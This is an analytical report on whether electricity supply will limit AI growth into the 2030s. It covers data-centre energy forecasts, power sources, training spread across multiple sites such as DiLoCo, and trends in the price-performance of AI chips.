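Power is the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Engineers usually give the power of a large site in gigawatts and a country's yearly energy use in terawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

Patel estimates that cooling and electrical losses add 20–30% to the power that computing equipment uses. Grids also keep spare power plants for breakdowns and hot days. PJM, the largest US grid operator, aims for about 20% more capacity than it expects to need. One gigawatt of chips therefore needs about 1.25 gigawatts at the site, which takes about 1.5 gigawatts of power plants to supply.

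### Why do forecasts for 2030 disagree?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

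The IEA's April 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that data centres would use about 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035 in its base case and about 1,700 in its fastest-growth case. The IEA's central projection has changed little since then, but the agency now sees a chance of higher demand after 2030, once shortages of chips and electrical equipment ease.

Some forecasts of AI growth are much higher, with about 300 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, which would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year at full load. The table shows how much the forecasts actually conflict.

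| Estimate for 2030 | Terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| 300 gigawatts at full load all year | 2,600 |
| The same, drawing 65% of capacity on average | 1,700 |
| The same, if capacity grows from 200 to 300 gigawatts during 2030 | 1,400 |
| IEA, all data centres | 1,000 |
| AI-focused data centres only, estimated from IEA figures | about 550 |

The 65% is an assumption, but data centres do use much less than their full capacity. Operators fill them with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

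The IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours include ordinary data centres that store files and run websites, which makes the conflict worse. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused sites to triple between 2025 and 2030. About three quarters of the expected growth in data-centre investment will go to AI sites, according to a Chinese summary of the agency's November report, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). If AI sites also account for three quarters of the growth in electricity use, they used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 550 in 2030.

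The policy assumptions behind the 1,000 terawatt-hour figure probably matter little. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they aren't yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The scenario leaves out future reforms that might speed up grid connections, but it doesn't cap data centres.

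Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumed growth rate. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025. At that rate, it would reach about 1,400 terawatt-hours in 2030, the same as the adjusted figure for 300 gigawatts. The IEA expects growth to slow to about 25% a year, enough to triple use in five years, because of shortages throughout the supply chain.

Construction under way suggests that the IEA's figure is too low. In March, Patel put worldwide additions at 20–30 gigawatts of computing equipment a year. If additions stayed at 25 gigawatts a year, data centres would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours in 2030, including cooling and assuming a 65% load. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA also uses satellites to track 93 large AI sites with about 50 gigawatts of planned capacity. At the same load, those sites alone would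 use about 285 terawatt-hours, about three quarters of the growth estimated above for AI.

Electricity statistics fit the IEA's projections better than Patel's. Data-centre demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's earlier projection. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that total US demand will grow by close to 2% in 2026, or about 85 terawatt-hours. The 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add that year would use about 140 terawatt-hours in a full year. New sites open throughout the year and some generate their own power, which explains part of the difference, but Patel may also be counting capacity that will be partly unused for a while. Data-centre demand of 1,000–1,300 terawatt-hours in 2030 fits both kinds of evidence better than 300 gigawatts of AI capacity does.

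### How much power would growing compute need?

Chips keep getting more energy-efficient, so power demand grows more slowly than compute. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study by a research institute for the electricity industry and Epoch AI, assumes that hardware performs 33–52% more operations per unit of electricity each year. With a gain of 40% a year, the calculation is

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ 1.4

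If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, power has to grow only 7%. If compute grows 2.5-fold, power has to grow 79%.

This calculation leaves out better software, which has helped cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year in recent years, according to the IEA. But people have responded by giving AI larger tasks, and making a video or running an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

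The formula assumes that companies replace old chips fast enough for the efficiency of their whole stock to rise 40% a year. If they keep old chips running, only the new chips are more efficient, so the companies need more power for the same amount of compute. The table shows both cases, starting from 100 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2030, including cooling, which is equivalent to about 550 terawatt-hours a year at a 65% load. It also assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year until then.

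| Growth in compute | Added in 2031, old chips replaced | Added in 2031, old chips kept | Added in 2035, old chips replaced | Added in 2035, old chips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 7 GW | 26 GW | 9 GW | 35 GW |
| 1.7-fold a year | 21 GW | 37 GW | 47 GW | 80 GW |
| 2.5-fold a year | 79 GW | 79 GW | 800 GW | 800 GW |

The middle row uses the growth rate left after the one-time sources of growth in training compute run out. Starting from 200 or 300 gigawatts would double or triple every figure.

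At 2.5-fold growth, AI would have about 1,800 gigawatts of capacity by 2035. At a 65% load, it would use more than a third as much electricity as the world used in 2025. Growth this fast would almost certainly hit a power limit, even if chip factories could keep up.

The slower paths are much easier to supply. In the IEA's 2025 base case, electricity use by data centres grows only about 5% a year between 2030 and 2035. If efficiency improved by 40% a year and companies replaced their old chips, even that growth would let compute grow about 1.5-fold a year.

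Companies keep every working chip when chips are scarce, but when power is scarce they can replace old chips with new ones that do several times as much work with the same electricity. A shortage of power would therefore slow compute growth less than it first appears, as long as companies could buy enough new chips.

These results depend heavily on energy efficiency. If it improved only 20% a year, growing compute 1.5-fold a year would require 25% more power each year. AI would then need to add 25 gigawatts in 2031 and about 60 in 2035, even if old chips were replaced.

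### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Large gas power plants are the standard choice for new data centres in the United States, where the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of data-centre electricity by 2030. The most efficient kind, a combined-cycle plant, uses waste heat from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. It costs about $1,500 per kilowatt.

Buyers wait about five years for a gas turbine, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings. Orders rose 70% in 2025. Only three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi) make the turbines for large combined-cycle plants. In the interview with Patel, the host recalled an estimate by Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, that the three companies could produce 60 gigawatts a year. If a third to a half of that went to AI, and grids kept their usual reserves, it could power about 15–25 gigawatts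 of new data centres a year. The manufacturers could raise output in the 2030s, but so far they are mostly expanding existing factories rather than building new ones.

Developers who can't wait for these turbines or for a grid connection install smaller generators on site. These include converted aircraft engines, ship engines, piston engines from truck-engine makers, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Patel tracks 16 makers of gas-fuelled generating equipment and expects several of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each. These generators cost up to about $3,500 per kilowatt, and many use more fuel than a combined-cycle plant.

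A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, because it can't draw power from the grid when one fails. AI data centres make this harder, since their load can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site needs.

The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States, but Patel reports orders for hundreds of gigawatts and expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own generation. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building, which makes the IEA's range more believable for 2030. Orders that slip past 2030 would still add to supply in the early 2030s, when perhaps 5–20 gigawatts a year is realistic.

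### Solar power with batteries

Solar farms avoid the turbine queue, and developers can often build one in a year or two. But even in a sunny desert, panels average about a quarter of their peak output, so a constant load of 1 gigawatt needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres. Because data centres also run at night, that load needs about 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries as well.

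At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the solar farm would cost about $7 billion. This is twice as much as the more expensive gas equipment, although solar needs no fuel. Cloudy weeks and short winter days would require more panels or a backup generator, so most developers would probably combine solar with gas.

Solar panel production wouldn't limit the growth of data centres. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of panels a year in the mid-2020s, enough for 150 gigawatts of constant load. If 5–10% of those panels went to AI, they could power roughly 7–15 gigawatts of new data centres a year. Import tariffs, local permits and a shortage of suitable land near data lines are more likely to limit growth.

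### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors suit data centres because they run day and night, but they will add little supply before the late 2030s. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. That is about $16,000 per kilowatt, roughly ten times the cost of a combined-cycle gas plant.

Technology companies have signed contracts that help reopen closed nuclear reactors, but each reactor supplies less than a gigawatt and only a few are in good enough condition to restart. Small factory-built reactors might eventually be quicker to build, but a design that opens its first commercial plant around 2030 would still need several years of operation and a new supply chain before it could add gigawatts every year.

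China takes about five to seven years to build a reactor and has approved around ten a year since 2022. Its reactors supply the general grid, so only a small part of that power will go to AI. It seems plausible that new reactors will add 1–3 gigawatts a year for AI worldwide in the early 2030s.

### Spare capacity on the grid

Grid operators build enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, and many of those plants stand idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that using this idle capacity could free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres. During the few hours of highest demand, the data centres would have to run on batteries or on extra power plants used only then.

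They could also cut their computing for those hours at little cost. By Patel's figures, an AI lab pays $10–13 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of compute, so stopping for 100 hours a year would waste about 1% of that, or $110–150 million. The lab would gain far more if a flexible connection let the data centre open even one month earlier.

The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to customers who agree to cut their demand at critical times. Batteries would make such cuts easier. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20–25 gigawatts of them by 2030, partly to smooth swings in their own power use.

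Two hundred gigawatts is probably too optimistic, because a data centre can't use spare power plants if the local power lines are already full. Patel also concedes that the regulation is "not easy". This is another one-time source, so if half of the 200 gigawatts became available over ten years, it would add 10 gigawatts a year and then stop.

### Data centres in orbit

Elon Musk argues that companies will put AI chips in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight and data centres don't need land permits. Patel expects this to make sense eventually, but not this decade.

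Cheap power in orbit is only a small advantage, since energy makes up about 10–15% of the cost of an AI cluster. The chips still come from the same factories, so moving them to orbit doesn't relieve a chip shortage, and it makes the shortage worse by delaying their use. If testing, packing and launching a chip took six extra months, it would lose a tenth of a five-year working life.

Chips on satellites would also be hard to repair. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation, according to Patel. Sometimes a technician only has to unplug the chip and plug it back in, but nobody can easily do that in orbit. Musk replies that chips rarely fail after an initial period, so companies could find the bad ones by testing them on the ground, though that testing is part of the delay.

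Large models also run on many chips that exchange data constantly. Links between Starlink satellites carry about 100 gigabits a second, while each chip in a data centre has a faster connection than that, and a rack holds 72 chips. Satellites could carry better lasers, but networking already makes up 15–20% of the cost of a ground-based cluster.

Adding 20 gigawatts of computing on satellites each year would take roughly 2,000 rocket flights, several times the world total in 2025. This assumes that satellites supply 100 watts of computing per kilogram and that each rocket carries 100 tonnes. At those rates, 1 gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 flights.

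Patel thinks chips could become plentiful and cheap enough around 2035 for energy to reach 30% of the cost. Orbital data centres could then matter in the late 2030s, but they are unlikely to add much before that.

### Adding up the supply

The yearly additions below are rough judgements. They count the power available to data centres, after allowing for spare generators.

| Source | Waiting or building time | Cost per kilowatt | Yearly addition for AI, early 2030s |
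|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About 5 years | $1,500 | 15–25 GW |
| On-site engines, small turbines and fuel cells | 1–3 years | Up to $3,500 | 5–20 GW |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | About $7,000 for constant supply | 5–15 GW |
| Nuclear | 5–15 years | $3,000 in China to $16,000 in the US | 1–3 GW |
| Spare grid capacity | Depends on regulators | Mainly batteries | 5–15 GW, until it runs out |
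| Orbit | Unproven at scale | Unknown | Almost none |
| Total | | | About 30–80 GW |

The total leaves out coal, wind and hydropower, so it may be somewhat low. It could also be too high, because the same shortages of transformers and workers affect every ground-based source.

If AI has 100 gigawatts at the end of 2030, this new supply is enough for compute to grow 1.5-fold a year. It is also enough for 1.7-fold growth until about 2035, but only if it is near the top of the range. If AI starts from 200 gigawatts, the new supply is still enough for 1.5-fold growth, but it would support 1.7-fold growth for only a few years, and only if companies replace old chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from 100 gigawatts would need about 140 gigawatts of new supply in 2032, far more than the total available.

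### Can AI companies pay their way past the delays?

AI companies can afford very expensive electricity. Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, and that doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. Tripling it would raise the cost by 14%, to about $1.60. AI labs have signed contracts to rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour.

The same holds for building power plants. One gigawatt of chips needs 1.25 gigawatts of power including cooling, and a site isolated from the grid might need 50% more generating capacity than that, or about 1.9 gigawatts. The generators would cost $6.6 billion at $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $2.8 billion at $1,500. The extra $3.8 billion is 8–10% of the cost of the data centre. If the more expensive generators let the site open a year sooner, it would earn $10–13 billion in rent in that year.

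Patel concludes from this that power won't stop AI from growing. Many companies can make engines and fuel cells, and their supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. This is a strong argument against a fixed limit on power supply, but transformers take time to build even when buyers pay high prices.

Electrical transformers, which change voltage, have lead times of two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. New grid connections take four to eight years in parts of the United States and Europe, and grid problems could delay up to 20% of planned data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*. Those figures come from a 2025 IEA report. Since then, the IEA has found that shortages of energy equipment have worsened.

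Skilled workers may be harder to find than equipment. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak, or roughly 4,200 per gigawatt. At that rate, building 80 gigawatts at once would take more than 330,000 people, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians in total. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple.

Developers are responding by moving work into factories. A crew can install a whole row of servers that arrives with its power, cooling and network connections in place, instead of wiring each rack on site. Patel expects factories in Asia to make more and more of these units. Ten years is enough time to train electricians and build such factories, so labour should limit growth less in 2035 than it does now.

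Local opposition could slow this growth. In some of the main markets, the planned data centres would use more electricity than the whole area does at its peak, according to 金融界. Residents worry about their bills and the environment. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can lower prices where the grid has spare power, because more users share the fixed costs. Such a customer can raise prices where supply is tight.

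AI's share of new electricity was small until recently, so most households had little reason to object to its growth. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) projects that world consumption will rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027, or by about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year. Adding 80 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, running at a 65% load, would use about 455 terawatt-hours, more than 40% of that annual increase. At that scale, AI companies would often outbid factories and households for electricity, and politicians would have a strong reason to intervene.

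These obstacles make a taper more likely than a stall because they affect different places at different times. A company that loses a permit in one state can build in another, or in India or Australia. The more serious risk is that power shortages slow growth before 2030, while the queues for turbines and grid connections are longest. In the 2030s, chip production is likely to limit growth more than power does if AI starts the decade with 100–200 gigawatts, but power is likely to be the tighter limit if it starts with 300.

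### The United States and China

More than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, by Patel's estimate, but China expands its electricity supply much faster. The IEA expects Chinese demand to grow 5.5% in 2026. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so that growth would add about 550 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The US increase is less than a sixth as large.

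China also builds far more power plants than the United States. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Solar and wind farms produce much less than their rated capacity on average, so the gap in usable electricity is smaller, but China still added several times as much.

Most of China's new electricity goes to industry, cooling and electric cars. A tenth of this year's increase would be enough for about 10 gigawatts of AI data centres. The government can approve power lines and sites quickly, and China makes much of the world's electrical equipment, including parts and materials that American data centres depend on. The IEA expects coal to supply nearly half the power for China's AI data centres.

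Cheap and plentiful power partly makes up for China's less efficient chips. If a Chinese chip used twice as much electricity for the same work, a Chinese company would need twice as many power plants, but it could get them more easily than an American company could. China can't use this advantage fully until its factories make many more chips, probably in the late 2030s. Until then, power will limit AI growth mainly in the United States, where most of the chips are.

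## Can training across many sites get around local power limits?

A company can train one model across many sites, so the power available at a single site doesn't have to limit its largest training run. The fibre-optic network between the sites would cost a small fraction of what the data centres cost. But the run would still need as many chips and about as much electricity as it would at one site.

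### Why do chips have to exchange updates?

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. In each training step, the model predicts the next word at every point in a large batch of text, and the chips calculate how to change each parameter slightly to improve the predictions. This list of changes is called the gradient. The chips apply it, then repeat the step with a new batch, hundreds of thousands or millions of times in a large run.

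The easiest way to spread training over long distances is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and each apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Without this step, each site would train a different model on only part of the text.

Chips inside a site also divide up the model, either by layers or by splitting the calculation within a layer. They must exchange data many times in every training step, so developers normally keep this work within one site.

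Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), call a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if many parties contribute the chips. A company can lay its own fibre between its campuses, while independent owners usually rely on the much slower public internet.

### How much time does the exchange take?

Suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. With 16 bits for each parameter, one gradient is 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Each site computes for 5 seconds, sends its gradient to the other site and waits for the other gradient to arrive. The share of each step lost is then

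sending time ÷ (sending time + 5 seconds)

| Connection | Time to send one gradient | Share of each step lost |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 megabits a second | 3 days | Over 99.99% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 97% |
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 76% |
| One pair of fibres, 51 terabits a second | 0.3 seconds | 6% |
| 120 pairs of fibres, 6 petabits a second | 0.008 seconds | 0.2% |

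The home upload speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the fibre speeds from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Real losses would be smaller, because a site can start sending the first parts of its gradient while it is still computing the rest. Adding more sites doesn't change the result much if they pass data around a ring, because each link then carries at most twice as much as it does with two sites.

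### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run around 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has about 300–800 megawatts of capacity that usually goes unused. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect new data centres built next to the plants. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million chips in total and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training used.

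The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text.
2. Once a batch reaches about 1.1 billion tokens, adding more text barely improves the gradient. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps, and each step can take at most 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.
3. One gradient is about 1.15 petabits, which takes 0.19 seconds to send at 6 petabits a second.
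4. The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. The exchange adds less than 5% to each step, or at most five days to the whole run.

Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. That estimate counts only fibre and switches, so the real cost could be several times higher. The network would also need about 350,000 devices to send and receive light signals, which would cost $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. Patel says that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and servers.

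Signals take time to travel between sites, however much fibre a company lays. In Epoch AI's design, this delay adds up to about 12 hours over the whole run. The useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so a run on 100 times as much text would need ten times as many steps. The delay would then add up to about five days, which developers could probably accept.

The power supply is a weaker part of the design than the network. During a heatwave across the eastern United States, the grid could need many of these gas plants on the same afternoon. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, and uses them only to show enough scattered capacity exists. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if the sites reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year.

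### How does DiLoCo reduce communication?

Sites with slower connections can exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method for doing this, whose name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a set number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others. The ordinary training algorithm it uses is the inner optimiser.
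3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find its total change.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the old parameters.
6. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

For M sites, the averaging and the outer update are

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

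v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is the copy at site m. The learning rate η sets the size of the update, and v is momentum, a running total of past changes that fades at a rate set by μ.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one site changes it to 0.90 and another to 0.84. The average decrease is 0.13, so plain averaging (η = 1 and μ = 0) gives 0.87. With momentum, a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls further.

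In the two-site example, the sites spent 97% of each step communicating over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If they exchange updates only every 500 steps, they compute for 2,500 seconds and then communicate for 160, so they lose 6% of their time. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces the loss to 1.6%.

Douillard and colleagues found that training with DiLoCo on eight groups of chips performed as well as conventional training while communicating 500 times less. But the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't give exactly the model that joint training would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the loss of quality from averaging as a drawback of the method.

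*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, measured the drift and found that the changes from different groups of chips point in almost unrelated directions. Eight of them partly cancelled out when averaged, leaving a change about a third as large as each one. The Google team therefore averaged the sizes and directions separately, which raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 with 16 groups.

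Performance losses grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from results in Charles and colleagues' *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute 1.5-fold. At the same rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one site to match its performance. A company that can afford dedicated fibre would do much better using conventional exchanges and losing 5% of its training time.

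### How well do its successors work?

Later methods reduce communication further and avoid some of the waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time while training continues. With 4-bit values, this reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold, according to Epoch AI. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the sites mix their copies of the model without making them identical after every round, and the results are comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

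Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting each group of chips train at its own speed. A central coordinator combines the model updates from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others carry on, and the failed group later copies a recent version of the model from one of them.

Smaller developers have trained larger models over the internet. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), volunteers each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a run that divided the model's layers among single chips in different places.

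| Test | Parameters | Sites | Communication saved | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, comparison with conventional training | 5 billion | 8 groups of chips | About 240-fold (simulated) | Text 69.8 vs 70.1, images 58.8 vs 58.7 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, US run | 12 billion | 8 groups in four regions | Needed only 2–5 gigabits a second | Tested for speed only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 volunteers at a time | About 4,400-fold | Close to Meta's Llama 2 70B |
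| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 5 data centres | 64-fold for data passed between layers | Too little training to judge |

The first row is the best evidence on quality, because both models trained on the same trillion tokens. In shorter runs with models of 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than conventional training on images and about the same on text. With 1.3 trillion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than conventional training on both. The quality gap therefore seems to shrink as training gets longer, and the 1.8-fold penalty for 23 sites may be an overestimate for frontier runs. But even the trillion-token comparison used less than one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

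*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter run across the United States was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same connections. The comparison favors DiLoCo because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, and the team calls it "somewhat contrived". Still, the run shows that DiLoCo can work over connections that companies already have.

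Covenant-72B is the largest completed run reported with these methods. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens required about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The volunteers exchanged changes every 30 steps. They sent only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits instead of 131,072. They saved whatever they left out and added part of it to the next round's changes.

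Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so communication took only 5.5% of the run's time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models trained on different text, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the method. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that such a model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now.

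Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used only about 1/700 as much compute. It trained on just 1.1 billion tokens because Cruz and colleagues stopped the run after about two days to save money. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on the same chips in one place, which is respectable for a method that sends data between layers over the internet.

The network behind Covenant-72B has since moved away from joint training. Participants in its next project trained separate models and competed to improve on the best one. The winner, with 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% across 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. A contest like this can produce a good small model, but it doesn't pool everyone's chips into one large run.

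Training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier soon. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest run Epoch had already counted in 2025. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 1/25 of the number used to train Grok 4.

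### What have large developers done?

Large developers already train across several data centres, but they publish few details. Google's US test is the best documented, although its model was small. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Transformer reports that Google's first Gemini model used more than one data centre, though it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were. Kryś and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as other examples.

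Training over longer distances also looks feasible. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is building a network for training across several regions that would include its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

Companies will probably still build the largest campuses they can before they spread one training run across the country. A network between sites creates more points of failure, and fibre that crosses several states needs many permits. Future training methods might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide. The developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

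Supplying 10 gigawatts to one place is hard. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6–7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer, which might go bankrupt or need less power than it promised. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to join several sites for training runs above 10 gigawatts, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that distributed runs could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by 2030, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single campus.

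### Why does reinforcement learning suit scattered sites?

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, requires sites to communicate frequently because they are all changing the same parameters. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and most of that work needs much less communication because many copies of the model can attempt the same problems independently. A program scores the attempts, and the training chips change the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

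An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. The training chips must also send the updated parameters, another 2 terabytes, to every site, but the sites can keep generating attempts in the meantime with a version of the model that is two to five steps old.

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 groups of chips. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts took four times as much compute as training. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt training site could use attempts generated by another 4 gigawatts of data centres almost anywhere. But Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, so even a company that specialises in training across many sites may prefer one site when it can get enough chips there.

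If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, local power limits will matter less. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining for its 10-gigawatt design as a worst case, and expects much of the compute in a real cluster of that size to go to generating attempts and training data.

### How much can joining sites add to compute growth?

Labs need to connect sites only for their largest jobs. They can already run models for users and do most experiments at separate sites. If a lab had 10 gigawatts of capacity and used a quarter of it for a final training run, it would need to connect only 2.5 gigawatts.

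Training across linked sites could make up for slower growth in the size of individual data centres. The record-setting sites due in 2028 have only about half the power that the recent trend predicts, so a company that linked two of them could bring the power available to a training run back to the trend. Anthropic's five new data centres have at most 430 megawatts of IT power each, but a fast network between them would let a single run use more than a gigawatt.

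Training across sites is another one-time source of growth. Once a lab has connected all its sites, its largest run can grow only as fast as its total compute, unless it takes chips away from other work. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine old and new chips and use idle ones for part of a run, which gets more from existing chips. That gain also ends when no idle chips are left.

Smaller sites can also open sooner. US requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, and smaller requests usually take less time. But opening every site a year earlier would give a lab more compute at any given date without making its compute grow faster.

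Drawing power from many sites makes it more likely that AI companies can use the 30–80 gigawatts that suppliers could add each year in the early 2030s, but it doesn't increase that total or the supply of chips. If chip production is the tighter limit, a company with ten well-connected sites can train no faster than one with the same number of chips on a single campus.

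## Will computation keep getting cheaper through the 2030s?

The amount of compute a dollar of AI hardware buys has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. It will probably keep growing in the 2030s, but at closer to 1.3-fold a year, because some of the recent gains came from changes that can't be repeated.

### How do analysts measure the trend?

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, a definition that Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses. Epoch AI calculates it for all the AI chips sold in a quarter:

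price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip doesn't look twice as good just because it uses shorter numbers.

By this measure, price-performance grew 1.49-fold a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced its Hopper chips. Because the data cover only one such change, the estimate could move a lot once they include sales of the next generation, Rubin.

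A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or 1.49-fold a year.

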